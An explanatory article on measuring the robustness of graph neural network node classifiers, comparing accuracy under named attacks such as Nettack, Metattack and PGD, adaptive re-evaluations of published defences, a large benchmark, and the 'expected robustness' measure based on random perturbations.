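# Measuring the robustness of graph neural networks for node classification: accuracy under named attacks and expected robustness from random sampling

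## What does it mean for a node classifier to be robust?

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Papers that cite one another form a graph, as do accounts that send one another money. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describes it. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes such a graph as input. One of the most common tasks for a GNN is node classification, in which it is given the whole graph and the correct labels of a few nodes and predicts the labels of the rest. The label might be the topic of a paper, the role of a protein in a cell or the type of customer behind an account.

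A node classifier is robust if small changes to the graph don't change its predictions. This definition doesn't specify which changes count as small, or whether robustness requires that no small change does damage or only that few do. Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy after a particular attack algorithm has altered the graph. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) proposes another measure, the probability that a randomly drawn change alters the output by more than a set amount. The paper says a model has "expected robustness" if this probability is low.

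### Cora, a standard test case

Much of the work on both measures uses Cora, a single citation graph of 2,708 papers. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and belongs to one of 7 classes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, treat citations as undirected edges. They train on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and measure accuracy on 1,000 others.

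Kipf and Welling give the number of edges in Cora as 5,429, while Abbahaddou and colleagues give 5,208. This small difference affects the size of an attack, which researchers often set as a share of the edges. A tenth of the edges is 543 on the older count and 521 on the newer. Cora is also a single graph, with no population of Coras to sample from, so any probability attached to a model's behaviour on Cora has to come from random changes to that graph.

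### How features travel along edges

The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the usual baseline. It consists of layers, and each layer computes

h⁽ˡ⁾ = φ(Ã h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾).

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is a table with one row of numbers per node, and h⁽⁰⁾ is the table of input features, X. The matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights the network learns. φ is a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Ã is A with each entry Aᵢⱼ divided by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of edges at nodes i and j. Kipf and Welling first link every node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own features. Abbahaddou and colleagues write à without mentioning these self-connections.

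In a small example, four nodes form a ring, 1–2–3–4–1, with a single feature that is 6 at node 1 and 0 elsewhere. If W is 1, φ changes nothing, because no number is negative. With self-connections, every node has three links, so every non-zero entry of à is 1/3 and a layer replaces each node's value with the average of its own and its two neighbours' values.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
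|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input feature | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After two layers | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| After one layer, with an edge 1–3 added | 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.5 | 1.73 |

Node 3 has no edge to node 1, yet two layers are enough to bring it a share of node 1's feature. If someone raises that feature from 6 to 9 and touches nothing else, node 3's value after two layers rises by 0.67. Adding one edge has wider effects. It opens a direct route from node 1 to node 3, and because both nodes now have more links, it also shrinks the weights on the edges they already had. (Without self-connections, one layer on the original ring would give 0, 3, 0, 3, and node 1 would lose its own feature entirely.)

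This mixing makes the model accurate. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN scored 79.8%, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network that treated each node separately. It was not obvious beforehand whether mixing also makes the model fragile. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) reasoned that a prediction based on many nodes might be harder to change, or that a change at one node might spread to others. Their experiments pointed to fragility, and later work agrees. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) note that adding or removing a few edges can push a GNN's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the graph.

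### Which changes count

Zügner and colleagues separate feature attacks, which alter X, from structure attacks, which alter A, as does *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a review by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), includes a third type, in which an attacker adds fake nodes and connects them to real ones.

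A budget, ε, limits the size of the change. All altered graphs G′ = (A′, X′) within distance ε of the original graph G make up the perturbation set, B_ε(G). What ε means depends on the distance. When features and edges are both zeros and ones, Zügner and colleagues count the flipped entries and cap the total. Abbahaddou and colleagues normalise the features into continuous values and, when they sample feature changes, measure how far each node's row of features has moved and take the largest of these distances:

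max over nodes i of ‖Xᵢ − X′ᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

A cap on flips limits the total, so a flip used on one node is not available for another. Under the maximum, however, all 2,708 nodes in Cora can move by the full ε at the same time. Two papers may therefore both use "small budget" for perturbation sets that have little in common.

Even a limit on the number of changed edges can allow more than it seems to. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) calculate that a budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes in Cora-ML, another citation graph. The average node there has 5.68 edges, so an attacker could replace whole neighbourhoods many times over. To prevent this, the paper adds a local budget, which caps the changes around each node. For a related reason, Zügner and colleagues required the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of edges per node.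 How much an attacker can realistically change depends on the application, and the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that a real adversary may not be able to rewrite arbitrary edges at all.

Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the data before the model trains on it. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) rates poisoning as more damaging. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) points out that evasion is an easier problem for the attacker, because the model stays fixed while the attacker searches for an effective alteration. Expected robustness applies to evasion, since its definition compares the same trained model's outputs on two inputs.

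Attackers also have different goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the predicted label of one chosen node. Zügner and colleagues' Nettack algorithm does this either by altering the node itself or by altering only other nodes. A fraudster, for example, might use hijacked accounts to change how a system classifies an account he doesn't control. In a global attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy across the whole test set. A year after Nettack, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) introduced the first global poisoning attack on node classifiers, now known as Metattack.

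### A model that only remembers

The usual experiment on Cora is transductive, meaning that the test papers are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels. Gosch and colleagues show that this makes evasion tests misleading. Any classifier can be given a memory that stores the clean training graph, so that at test time it ignores the graph it receives and classifies the stored one. Its clean accuracy is unchanged and no attack has any effect, even though the model has learned nothing about resisting changes.

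This happens in practice. When Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible GNN on attacked versions of Cora, and on labels that an earlier model had guessed from the clean graph, its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe changes to the edges. They conclude that the GNN had memorised the link between each node's features and its guessed label.

Random sampling does not avoid this problem. A model that always returns memorised answers gives the same output for every altered graph, so the probability of a changed output is zero. Researchers can prevent this by using the inductive setting, in which they keep the test nodes out of the training graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluate their attack this way. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do the same for a defence in *AuditVotes*, partly because real graphs such as financial networks keep gaining nodes.

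### Three quantities

Let f be a trained classifier and G a clean graph, with a fixed set of test nodes whose true labels are known. Let acc(G′) be the share of those nodes that f labels correctly when its input is G′. "Robustness" can then mean any of three different numbers.

*True worst-case accuracy* is the lowest accuracy anywhere in the perturbation set:

min over G′ in B_ε(G) of acc(G′).

*Accuracy under attack* is the accuracy at a single point, the altered graph G′ₐ that a named attack a returns after searching the set:

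acc(G′ₐ), with G′ₐ in B_ε(G).

*Expected vulnerability*, in its simplest form, is the probability of failure under a random draw:

P[ d(f(G′), f(G)) > σ ], with G′ drawn at random from B_ε(G),

where d measures the difference between two outputs and σ is the threshold above which a difference counts as a failure.

A security engineer would want to know the true minimum accuracy, but it can rarely be computed. Cora's 2,708 nodes form 3,665,278 pairs, and an attacker could add or remove an edge between the two nodes in any pair. There are about 6.7 trillion ways to make exactly two such changes, and published budgets run to hundreds. If the attacker can change continuous features, the set of possible perturbations is infinite. Attacks therefore search only part of the set, so the accuracy they leave may be well above the true minimum but never below it. For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues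 treat an attack as an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation in the set changes a given prediction.

Accuracy measured under an attack can be considerably higher than the minimum. The attack of Akhondzadeh and colleagues lowered accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier one, so at least some of the earlier figures were not minima. Many papers obscure this difference by calling accuracy under attack "worst-case accuracy", as Abbahaddou and colleagues do when they describe how others test defences.

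Expected vulnerability requires a distribution from which to draw G′, but no search. Abbahaddou and colleagues choose a uniform distribution. They argue that worst-case tests ignore how attacks vary and how likely each is to occur. They also leave the true labels out of their definition, reasoning that an attacker would not have them. A perturbation that corrects a wrong prediction raises accuracy, but it can still count as a failure because it changes the output.

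A made-up example shows how the three differ. The perturbation set contains ten altered graphs, and the test set contains five nodes, all of which the model classifies correctly on the clean graph. The model's predicted labels stay the same on nine of the altered graphs, but on the tenth it mislabels one node. Any changed label counts as a failure, and each altered graph is equally likely to be drawn.

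| Quantity | Value in the toy case |
|---|---|
| True worst-case accuracy | 80% |
| Accuracy under an attack that finds the tenth graph | 80% |
| Accuracy under an attack that misses it | 100% |
| Expected vulnerability | 1/10 |

The expected vulnerability of 1/10 is not an accuracy and can't be converted into one. It also differs from average accuracy over the ten graphs, which is 98%. If the tenth graph spoiled all five labels instead of one, true worst-case accuracy would fall from 80% to zero, but expected vulnerability would stay at 1/10. If three of the ten graphs each spoiled one label, expected vulnerability would triple, but worst-case accuracy would still be 80%. Worst-case accuracy measures how bad the damage can get, while expected vulnerability measures how common it is, so a model can easily do better than another on one measure and worse on the other.

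Accuracy under attack also depends on how well the attack searches for harmful changes to the graph. A better search can lower it from 100% to 80% with the same model, graph and budget.

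## Why does accuracy under attack depend on the attack?

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, because the graph that an attack returns is itself part of the perturbation set:

min over G′ in B_ε(G) of acc(G′) ≤ acc(G′ₐ).

The gap between accuracy under attack and worst-case accuracy depends on how well the attack searches for changes that cause misclassification. Accuracy can stay high because the search is poor or because the model is robust, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

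The same problem affects comparisons. Suppose an attack leaves model M with 80% accuracy and model N with 75%. M looks more robust, but the true minima could be 60% for M and 70% for N if the attack happens to suit N better. (For a poisoning attack the inequality still holds, but acc(G′) then means the accuracy of a model trained on G′.)

### How the common attacks search

Even on Cora, no attack can try every combination of edge changes, so most attacks use gradients. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that rises as the model's predictions get worse, and computes how fast it would rise if each entry of the adjacency matrix A changed slightly. With one such calculation, the attacker can rank millions of possible edge flips without trying any of them. The simplest method, the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), computes the gradient once and flips the top-ranked edges until the budget runs out.

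Nettack works on a simpler stand-in for the model, which researchers call a surrogate. As Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, describe it, the surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function φ. The two weight matrices then merge into one matrix W, and the class scores for all nodes are Ã²XW. If the target node v originally has label c₀, Nettack tries to raise

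max over c ≠ c₀ of [Ã²XW]ᵥ,c − [Ã²XW]ᵥ,c₀,

which is the lead of the best rival label over the original one. It scores the candidate changes, makes the best one, and repeats. A search of this kind is greedy, because it takes the best single step each time and never undoes one.

Metattack poisons the training graph, so it has to take account of how the model will train on the altered edges. It treats the graph as a setting of the training process, in the way that an engineer might treat the learning rate, and computes

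∇_G L_atk(f_θ*(G)), where θ* = the weights that training on G produces.

The attacker computes this "meta-gradient" by differentiating through the training steps. Metattack greedily flips one edge at a time, recomputing the meta-gradient on the new graph after each flip.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) temporarily allows fractions of edges by giving each possible flip a probability between 0 and 1. The attack moves these probabilities along the gradient, then projects them back so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget. At the end it has to return to whole edges. The version that Mujkanovic and colleagues use draws 100 graphs from the final probabilities, all within the budget, and keeps the most damaging one. Unlike a greedy attack, PGD can undo earlier changes.

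PGD needs a probability for every pair of nodes, which takes a lot of memory on large graphs. OGB-Arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, has about 14.3 billion pairs. At four bytes each, the probabilities alone would take up 57 gigabytes. PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) avoids this by working on one random block of possible flips at a time.

DICE, an older method whose name stands for "delete internally, connect externally", removes random edges between nodes with the same label and adds random edges between nodes with different labels. It takes little compute and uses no gradients or other information about the model.

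### How a search can fail

The first difficulty is that a gradient describes a very small change, while an edge is either there or not. This can mislead an attack. Suppose a model scores a node by averaging n values, its own and its neighbours', and the current average is 1. The attacker wants to lower the score by adding one edge to a node with value s. If the new edge has weight w, the score becomes (n + ws)/(n + w), and its slope at w = 0 is (s − 1)/n.

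| | n | s | Slope at w = 0 | Actual change at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 2 | −3 | −2.0 | −1.33 |
| Edge B | 5 | −8 | −1.8 | −1.50 |

An attack that follows the gradient picks edge A, even though edge B does more damage. PGD has a related weakness, because the best fractional graph may become a mediocre one after rounding. Abbahaddou and colleagues say this is why PGD has limited success on edges, while it is powerful on continuous features.

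An attack can also maximise the wrong loss. Many attackers reuse the cross-entropy loss from training, which is −ln p for a node whose true label gets probability p. In a two-class problem, lowering p from 0.4 to 0.01 for a node that the model already misclassifies raises the loss by 3.69 and changes no prediction. The loss rises by only 0.29 when another node's p falls from 0.6 to 0.45, even though this changes the node's predicted label. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will therefore use its budget on the first node. Mujkanovic and colleagues use losses that level off once a node is misclassified, so that the search moves on to nodes whose predictions it can still change.

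Computing the attack on a surrogate model instead of the defended one can also overstate robustness. Jaccard-GCN, a widely cited defence, deletes every edge between nodes whose features overlap too little, then passes the graph to a GCN. Attacks on an undefended GCN tend to add these edges because linking dissimilar nodes reduces its accuracy most. If a researcher tests Jaccard-GCN on a graph altered to attack a plain GCN, the defence deletes much of the attack and accuracy stays high. An attacker who knew about the filter would consider only edges that pass it.

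Finally, a defence may block the gradient without removing the weakness. SVD-GCN replaces A with a low-rank approximation, a simplified matrix that keeps only its main patterns. The gradients through this step are very unstable, so an attack that follows them goes astray. Mujkanovic and colleagues got round the problem by writing the altered matrix as A + δA and replacing the approximation with

LRA(A) + δA ∘ Weight(A),

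where LRA stands for the low-rank approximation and Weight(A) estimates how well each new edge would survive it. This substitute has usable gradients. They used it only to find the perturbation, then tested the perturbation on the original defence.

### The 2022 re-evaluation of defences

In computer vision, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already shown that attackers could easily bypass 10 methods for detecting altered images. With Anish Athalye, they later broke 7 of the 9 defences they studied, because those seven relied on obscured gradients. At NeurIPS 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues showed that GNN research had the same problem. They surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost nobody had tested one with an adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers usually transferred an attack from a plain GCN instead.

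They grouped the defences by method and, before running any experiments, chose seven, usually the most cited in each group. They then designed a custom attack for each. To avoid dismissing a defence because of poor settings, they tuned each one to resist their attacks as well as possible without losing clean accuracy. They tuned the undefended GCN the same way.

The tests covered evasion and poisoning, both against the whole test set and against single nodes, on the citation graphs Cora-ML and Citeseer. At each budget, the researchers kept the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks had reached. For attacks on the whole test set, they summarised the curve of accuracy against budget as an area called RAUC. This area adds up the model's accuracy advantage over a network that ignores edges, until the advantage disappears. RAUC runs from 0 for a model that is no better than that network to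 1 for a model that is always right.

The evasion results on Cora-ML include the area after the attack built for a plain GCN and the area after the attack built for the defence itself.

| Model | Attack transferred from the GCN | Attack built for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | – | 0.21 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 |
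| RobustGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The transferred column uses an attack designed for the undefended GCN, so it is unfair to compare the GCN's 0.21 with the defences' scores, which are all higher. When the attack is designed for each model separately, three defences score below the GCN and ProGNN ties with it. GNNGuard, which ignores edges between nodes with dissimilar representations, drops from second among the seven defences to sixth.

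Across all the settings, adaptive attacks lowered the area by an average of 40%. This is a relative fall in a summary score, not a loss of 40 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy still fell drastically for some models. With a budget of 5% of the edges, the adaptive evasion attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 9%.

The custom attacks also differed from one another. The most effective attack on SVD-GCN added edges to well-connected nodes, which had about 20 edges each, while the attack on the plain GCN added them to nodes with about 2. Deleting edges was unusually helpful against GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. A single fixed attack is therefore unlikely to find the weak point of every model. Designing a first working attack took half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that people who propose a defence should be responsible for trying to break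 it.

Some later papers do test their defences against adaptive attacks. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests its defence against both ordinary poisoning and an attacker who knows every detail of the defence. *RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that adds synthetic edges to the training graph, and its tests include attacks on the graph after that step. The defence still outperformed the one it builds on, but the paper limits this claim to the tested attacks at one fixed budget. Adaptive testing is not yet routine, and *GPromptShield* (2026) still describes it as a "proposed" standard. The same paper explains that defences that look for one property of added edges fail because an attacker can choose edges that lack it. As an alternative, it discusses training a detector to learn what attacked edges look like in general. The detector learns from edges that an attack generated, so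 its success may still depend on which attack was used.

### A benchmark with over 453,000 runs

Attacks differ in more than their search methods. Researchers also choose which nodes to target and which version of a model to test, and Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, show that both choices can change the result. They compared seven attacks, including a simple baseline of their own, on six datasets. They report 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 went into choosing model settings. (The rows of their tables add up to about 432,600. The published totals seem to include some runs that didn't take place, but this affects none of the accuracy results.)

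Many earlier studies of targeted attacks chose their target nodes by the rule in the Nettack paper: ten with the largest classification margin (the lead of the correct label over its closest rival), ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. Few nodes in a citation graph have many edges, so this rule tends to leave out well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues use 50 correctly classified nodes: ten with the most edges, ten with the fewest, ten with the largest margin, ten with the smallest and ten at random. Even without a defence, the attacks changed the labels of only 5% to 28% of the well-connected nodes, so a study that omits these nodes makes GNNs look more fragile.

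The benchmark also tunes every model on clean validation data before attacking it, as an engineer would before deployment. Many earlier studies attacked models with fixed settings instead. Tuning changed the misclassification rate of an architecture called GIN under a poisoning attack called SGA by about 15% on average. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but on PubMed, a larger citation graph, tuning sometimes made them harder to attack.

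For each setting, Ngo and colleagues made 750 attempts to flip a label, spread over five random splits of the data and three training runs per split. The results below are for evasion attacks on Cora in which the attacker may change one edge per target.

| Attack | GCN labels flipped | GNNGuard labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND (the simple baseline) | 13.20% | 6.27% |
| SGA | 26.27% | 8.40% |
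| FGA | 27.87% | 6.67% |
| GOttack | 28.53% | 8.40% |
| PGD | 29.33% | 6.80% |
| Nettack | 29.60% | 6.80% |
| PR-BCD | 32.13% | 8.13% |

The same kind of model, on the same graph and with the same budget, fails in 99 of 750 attempts under the baseline, which picks edges using only node degrees and features, and in 241 under PR-BCD. The ranking of the six published attacks is less certain because the differences between adjacent attacks are smaller than the spreads the paper gives for the GCN. Those spreads are about ±0.04, which only make sense as fractions, or four percentage points.

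On other graphs the choice of attack matters far more. Squirrel is a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often have different labels. With one edge change, Nettack flipped 1.87% of a GCN's labels there, while PR-BCD flipped 69.87%. Judged by Nettack alone, the GCN would have seemed almost immune. On OGB-Arxiv, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours. SGA, which searches a small part of the graph around each target, flipped 36.67% of the labels with one edge change, compared with 23.33% for PR-BCD.

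### Should a benchmark include fully adaptive attacks?

Ngo and colleagues rate GNNGuard as the best defence on the three citation graphs where they tested it. On average, the attacks succeeded on 5.46% of its targets with one edge change and 17.61% with five. Against RobustGCN, they succeeded on 28.76% and 55.57%, slightly more than the average for undefended models. In the 2022 study, however, GNNGuard was one of the defences that did worse than an undefended GCN.

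The two studies differ in what they allow the attacker to know. Ngo and colleagues exclude attacks designed to defeat a particular defence from their benchmark, because they want to model a practical contest in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. Their attacker sees the training data and labels and uses them to build a surrogate model. Mujkanovic and colleagues partly agree with this reasoning, noting that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything and that transferred attacks are therefore relevant to security.

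But they give two reasons for testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. A tighter upper bound on robustness requires the strongest attack available, regardless of who might carry it out. A model that withstands such an attacker is also less likely to have a weakness that someone else discovers later. Withstanding a transferred attack shows only that the defence suppresses the changes that hurt the surrogate model.

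The benchmark gives some evidence that its attacks are weak against defended models. The simple baseline, which optimises nothing, caused the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings with defended models on the citation graphs. Against GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered features, it was the best attack in 26 of 30 comparisons. If a method that ignores the model so often beats methods designed to exploit it, those methods are probably failing to find the most damaging changes.

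Ngo and colleagues ran one partly adaptive test, optimising PR-BCD directly against the defended models. The results differed only marginally from those of the transferred version, which gives their findings some support. But Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned that running a standard gradient attack through a defence may produce only a weak adaptive attack. Their own attacks on difficult defences needed further steps, such as replacing components that blocked the gradient. GNNGuard's low misclassification rates are therefore good evidence of how it performs against attackers who don't know it is there, but much weaker evidence of how it performs in the worst case.

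On Chameleon, another network of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of 0.00 under every attack because it deleted every edge in the graph, so no change to the edges could affect it. The benchmark only targets nodes that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so this rate doesn't show whether deleting the edges lowered GNNGuard's clean accuracy.

### How the ranking of models changes

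Abbahaddou and colleagues mainly study changes to features, but they also test seven models against an attacker who can change up to 10% of the graph's edges. One of the models is their own defence, GCORN, which keeps each layer's weight matrix close to orthonormal so that the layer doesn't magnify small changes. Another, Parseval regularisation, is a penalty added during training for the same purpose. The accuracies and ranks on Cora are as follows:

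| Model | Metattack | PGD | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCORN | 77.3% (1st) | 79.9% (1st) | 78.9% (3rd) |
| Jaccard-GCN | 75.4% (2nd) | 78.3% (3rd) | 76.9% (4th) |
| GNNGuard | 74.4% (3rd) | 75.0% (5th) | 75.6% (5th) |
| SVD-GCN | 73.6% (4th) | 71.6% (7th) | 72.2% (7th) |
| Undefended GCN | 73.0% (5th) | 76.7% (4th) | 74.9% (6th) |
| Parseval regularisation | 71.9% (6th) | 78.4% (2nd) | 79.7% (1st) |
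| RobustGCN | 69.2% (7th) | 72.0% (6th) | 79.6% (2nd) |

RobustGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers, comes last under Metattack and second under DICE. Its accuracy differs by 10.4 points between the two attacks. The standard deviation is 0.3 in both cases, so chance variation between training runs is not a plausible explanation. Someone who tested only with DICE could recommend RobustGCN as a defence, even though it does worse than no defence under Metattack.

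Which attack is stronger also depends on the model. On PubMed, the undefended GCN keeps 60.7% accuracy under Metattack, which differentiates through training, and 79.4% under DICE, which makes random changes guided by labels. The order reverses for GNNGuard, which keeps 84.8% under Metattack and 77.8% under DICE. One would expect this pattern if Metattack had run on an undefended surrogate and GNNGuard had then discarded many of the added edges.

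SVD-GCN shows most clearly how loose such bounds can be. On Cora-ML, Abbahaddou and colleagues report that it keeps between 58.7% and 73.1% accuracy when the attacks change 10% of the edges. In the 2022 study, an adaptive attack with a budget of 2% of the edges reduced its accuracy to below 24%. The two studies trained their models differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the adaptive attack did far more damage with a fifth of the budget.

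GCORN ranks first in 8 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack in the 2024 paper, and on Cora it beats GNNGuard under all three attacks. In the later benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which attacks single nodes, GCORN lost an average of 21.10% of its targets to one edge change, about four times as many as GNNGuard. GNNGuard is the best defence in one study, middling in another and worse than no defence in a third. The studies also differ in their budgets, targets and training, so each ranking holds only for the conditions tested.

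### What a successful attack proves

Attacks are still informative. A successful attack produces a specific altered graph, and anyone with the model can run it on that graph and count the mistakes. The true worst-case accuracy can be no higher than the accuracy they observe, regardless of how the attacker found the graph or how likely such a graph is to arise by chance. SVD-GCN's 9% accuracy shows that it is not robust to changes in 5% of the edges, and this would be true even if a billion random changes of the same size had left every prediction intact.

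An unsuccessful attack proves much less, but several attacks together are better than one. If they all stay within the same perturbation set, the lowest accuracy among them is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and adding another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged. For RobustGCN on Cora, this bound is 69.2% rather than 79.6%, provided all three attacks act at the same stage, either before or after training. GCORN's lowest accuracy is 77.3%, the highest such figure among the seven models, although a custom attack might lower it further.

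Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their study so that others can add them to a collection for testing defences. Testing a new defence on these graphs takes little computation, and a single graph on which its advantage disappears refutes a claim of worst-case robustness. A defence that passes may still not be robust in the worst case. For example, SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had lacked the graphs made specifically for it.

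An attack designed for one model can harm that model less than an attack designed for another. In the poisoning tests on Cora-ML, the attack designed for the undefended GCN reduced the GCN's area to 0.12, while graphs designed to attack ProGNN reduced it to 0.10. A larger and more varied collection of attacks brings the upper bound closer to the true minimum, but only a certificate can give a lower bound.

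## What exactly does expected robustness measure?

Abbahaddou and colleagues introduced expected vulnerability because worst-case tests don't account for how much attacks vary or how likely each one is. They suggest using it alongside existing measures, as a "security checkpoint", when nobody knows which attacks a model will face.

Similar arguments appear in work on deep learning more generally. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts the worst-case question of whether any input in the perturbation set fools the model with the question of what proportion of the set does. *PRBench* (2025) defends the second question on practical grounds, since many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. That standard is sensible for accidental errors, such as sensor noise, but less obviously right for an attacker, who deliberately looks for the rare harmful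 change.

### The definition, piece by piece

The definition starts with a distance between two graphs:

d(G, G′) = min over P of ( α‖A − PA′Pᵀ‖₂ + β‖X − PX′‖₂ ).

The weights α and β set how much changes to edges and features add to the distance. P stands for a renumbering of the nodes, so two copies of a graph that list the nodes in different orders have a distance of zero. The norm ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm, the most a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1.

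Each of these choices has odd consequences for node classification. Swapping two nodes in the list gives an input distance of zero but also swaps their rows in the output, so the output appears to change. Under the spectral norm, the distance also doesn't align with the number of edited edges, although Abbahaddou and colleagues say it does when nodes have no features. Adding one edge to Cora gives a distance of α, and so does adding 1,354 edges that pair off all 2,708 nodes (assuming that none of the pairs already shares an edge).

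For feature changes, they set α to 0 and β to 1. Taken literally, this gives edge changes no weight, so the perturbation set would contain every possible set of edges. In practice, they hold the edges fixed, keep the nodes in order and limit how much each node's features can change, which avoids these problems.

This distance determines which altered graphs belong to the perturbation set B_ε(G). The model's output f(G) is a matrix with one row per node and one column per class, and the definition compares two such matrices. Expected vulnerability is

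Adv_ε[f] = P[ ‖f(G′) − f(G)‖ > σ ],

where G comes from the distribution of clean graphs and G′ is a uniform random draw from B_ε(G).

Abbahaddou and colleagues first write this probability with only the clean graph G as random. This could mean the probability that a clean graph has at least one harmful alteration nearby, which would be a worst-case measure. In the earlier toy example, where one of ten altered graphs is harmful, this reading gives 1 instead of 1/10. Their second formula, which they use for estimation, treats both the clean and the altered graph as random and gives 1/10. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes a related problem with the term "probabilistic robustness", which is often ambiguous because authors can choose which variable to treat as random.

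A model is robust at level γ if Adv_ε[f] ≤ γ. For example, a model with an expected vulnerability of 0.03 is robust at γ = 0.05 but not at γ = 0.01. Expected robustness is therefore a yes-or-no property, but researchers report the vulnerability, for which lower is better. The property's formal name lists the two distances, ε and γ, but omits σ and the uniform distribution, even though changing either can make a robust model non-robust.

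The word "expected" refers to the average of an indicator that is 1 if the output changes by more than σ and 0 otherwise, not to the average amount of damage.

### A changed output may not be a mistake

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of failure. The altered input may receive a different prediction from the original input, a prediction that differs from the original's correct label, or a prediction that is wrong for the altered input itself. These often coincide, but they can come apart when the model was wrong to begin with or when the alteration changes the correct label. For a single paper in a citation graph, with possible labels A and B, the cases are as follows:

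| Correct label, before → after | Predicted label, before → after | Prediction changed? | Differs from original correct label? | Wrong for altered paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | A → B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A → A | B → A | Yes | No | No |
| A → A | B → B | No | Yes | Yes |
| A → B | A → A | No | No | Yes |
| A → B | A → B | Yes | Yes | No |

Expected vulnerability depends on whether the perturbation changes the model's output, while accuracy under attack depends on whether the output after the perturbation matches the original correct label. The two measures disagree when the perturbation corrects a wrong prediction (B → A, where A is the correct label) and when the model is wrong both before and after it (B → B).

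A model that gives every paper the same label with the same confidence has an expected vulnerability of zero, as does the memorising model described earlier. Expected vulnerability is therefore informative only alongside the model's clean accuracy.

### One event for the whole graph

Each random draw produces one altered graph, and under the definition the whole draw counts as either a success or a failure. Abbahaddou and colleagues say that in node classification, σ sets how many nodes an attack must affect to count as successful. They point out that a single flipped label may be a threat in some applications, while others can tolerate a few.

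A more familiar way to summarise the same draws would be to calculate how often each node's predicted label changes, then average over the nodes. *PRBench* similarly defines robustness for each input as the probability that a random perturbation leaves its predicted label unchanged.

The two summaries can differ greatly, as with two hypothetical models on a graph with 2,708 nodes. In model M, each node's label flips in one draw out of 1,000, independently of the others. In model N, every label flips in one draw out of 1,000, and no labels flip in the other draws.

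| | Average flip probability per node | Probability of at least 1 flip | Probability of more than 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.1% | 93% | about 0.01% |
| Model N | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The average per node does not distinguish between the models. M looks almost 1,000 times as vulnerable as N if a single flip counts as a failure, but N is more vulnerable if failure requires more than ten flips. A real GNN probably falls between M and N, because neighbouring nodes share features and their labels are likely to flip together.

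Someone who runs a fraud detector and reviews accounts one by one would probably care about the average. The graph-level event is more relevant to someone who needs the whole output to be usable. A researcher who saves the predicted labels can get both summaries from the same random draws with almost no extra computation.

### Is σ really a number of nodes?

The explanation of σ as a number of nodes would be correct if the output distance counted flipped labels. But Abbahaddou and colleagues measure that distance in their experiments as the spectral norm of the difference between the two output matrices, divided by 2√N, where N is the number of nodes. Their proof of an upper bound on expected vulnerability also treats σ as a threshold on the norm of the output difference.

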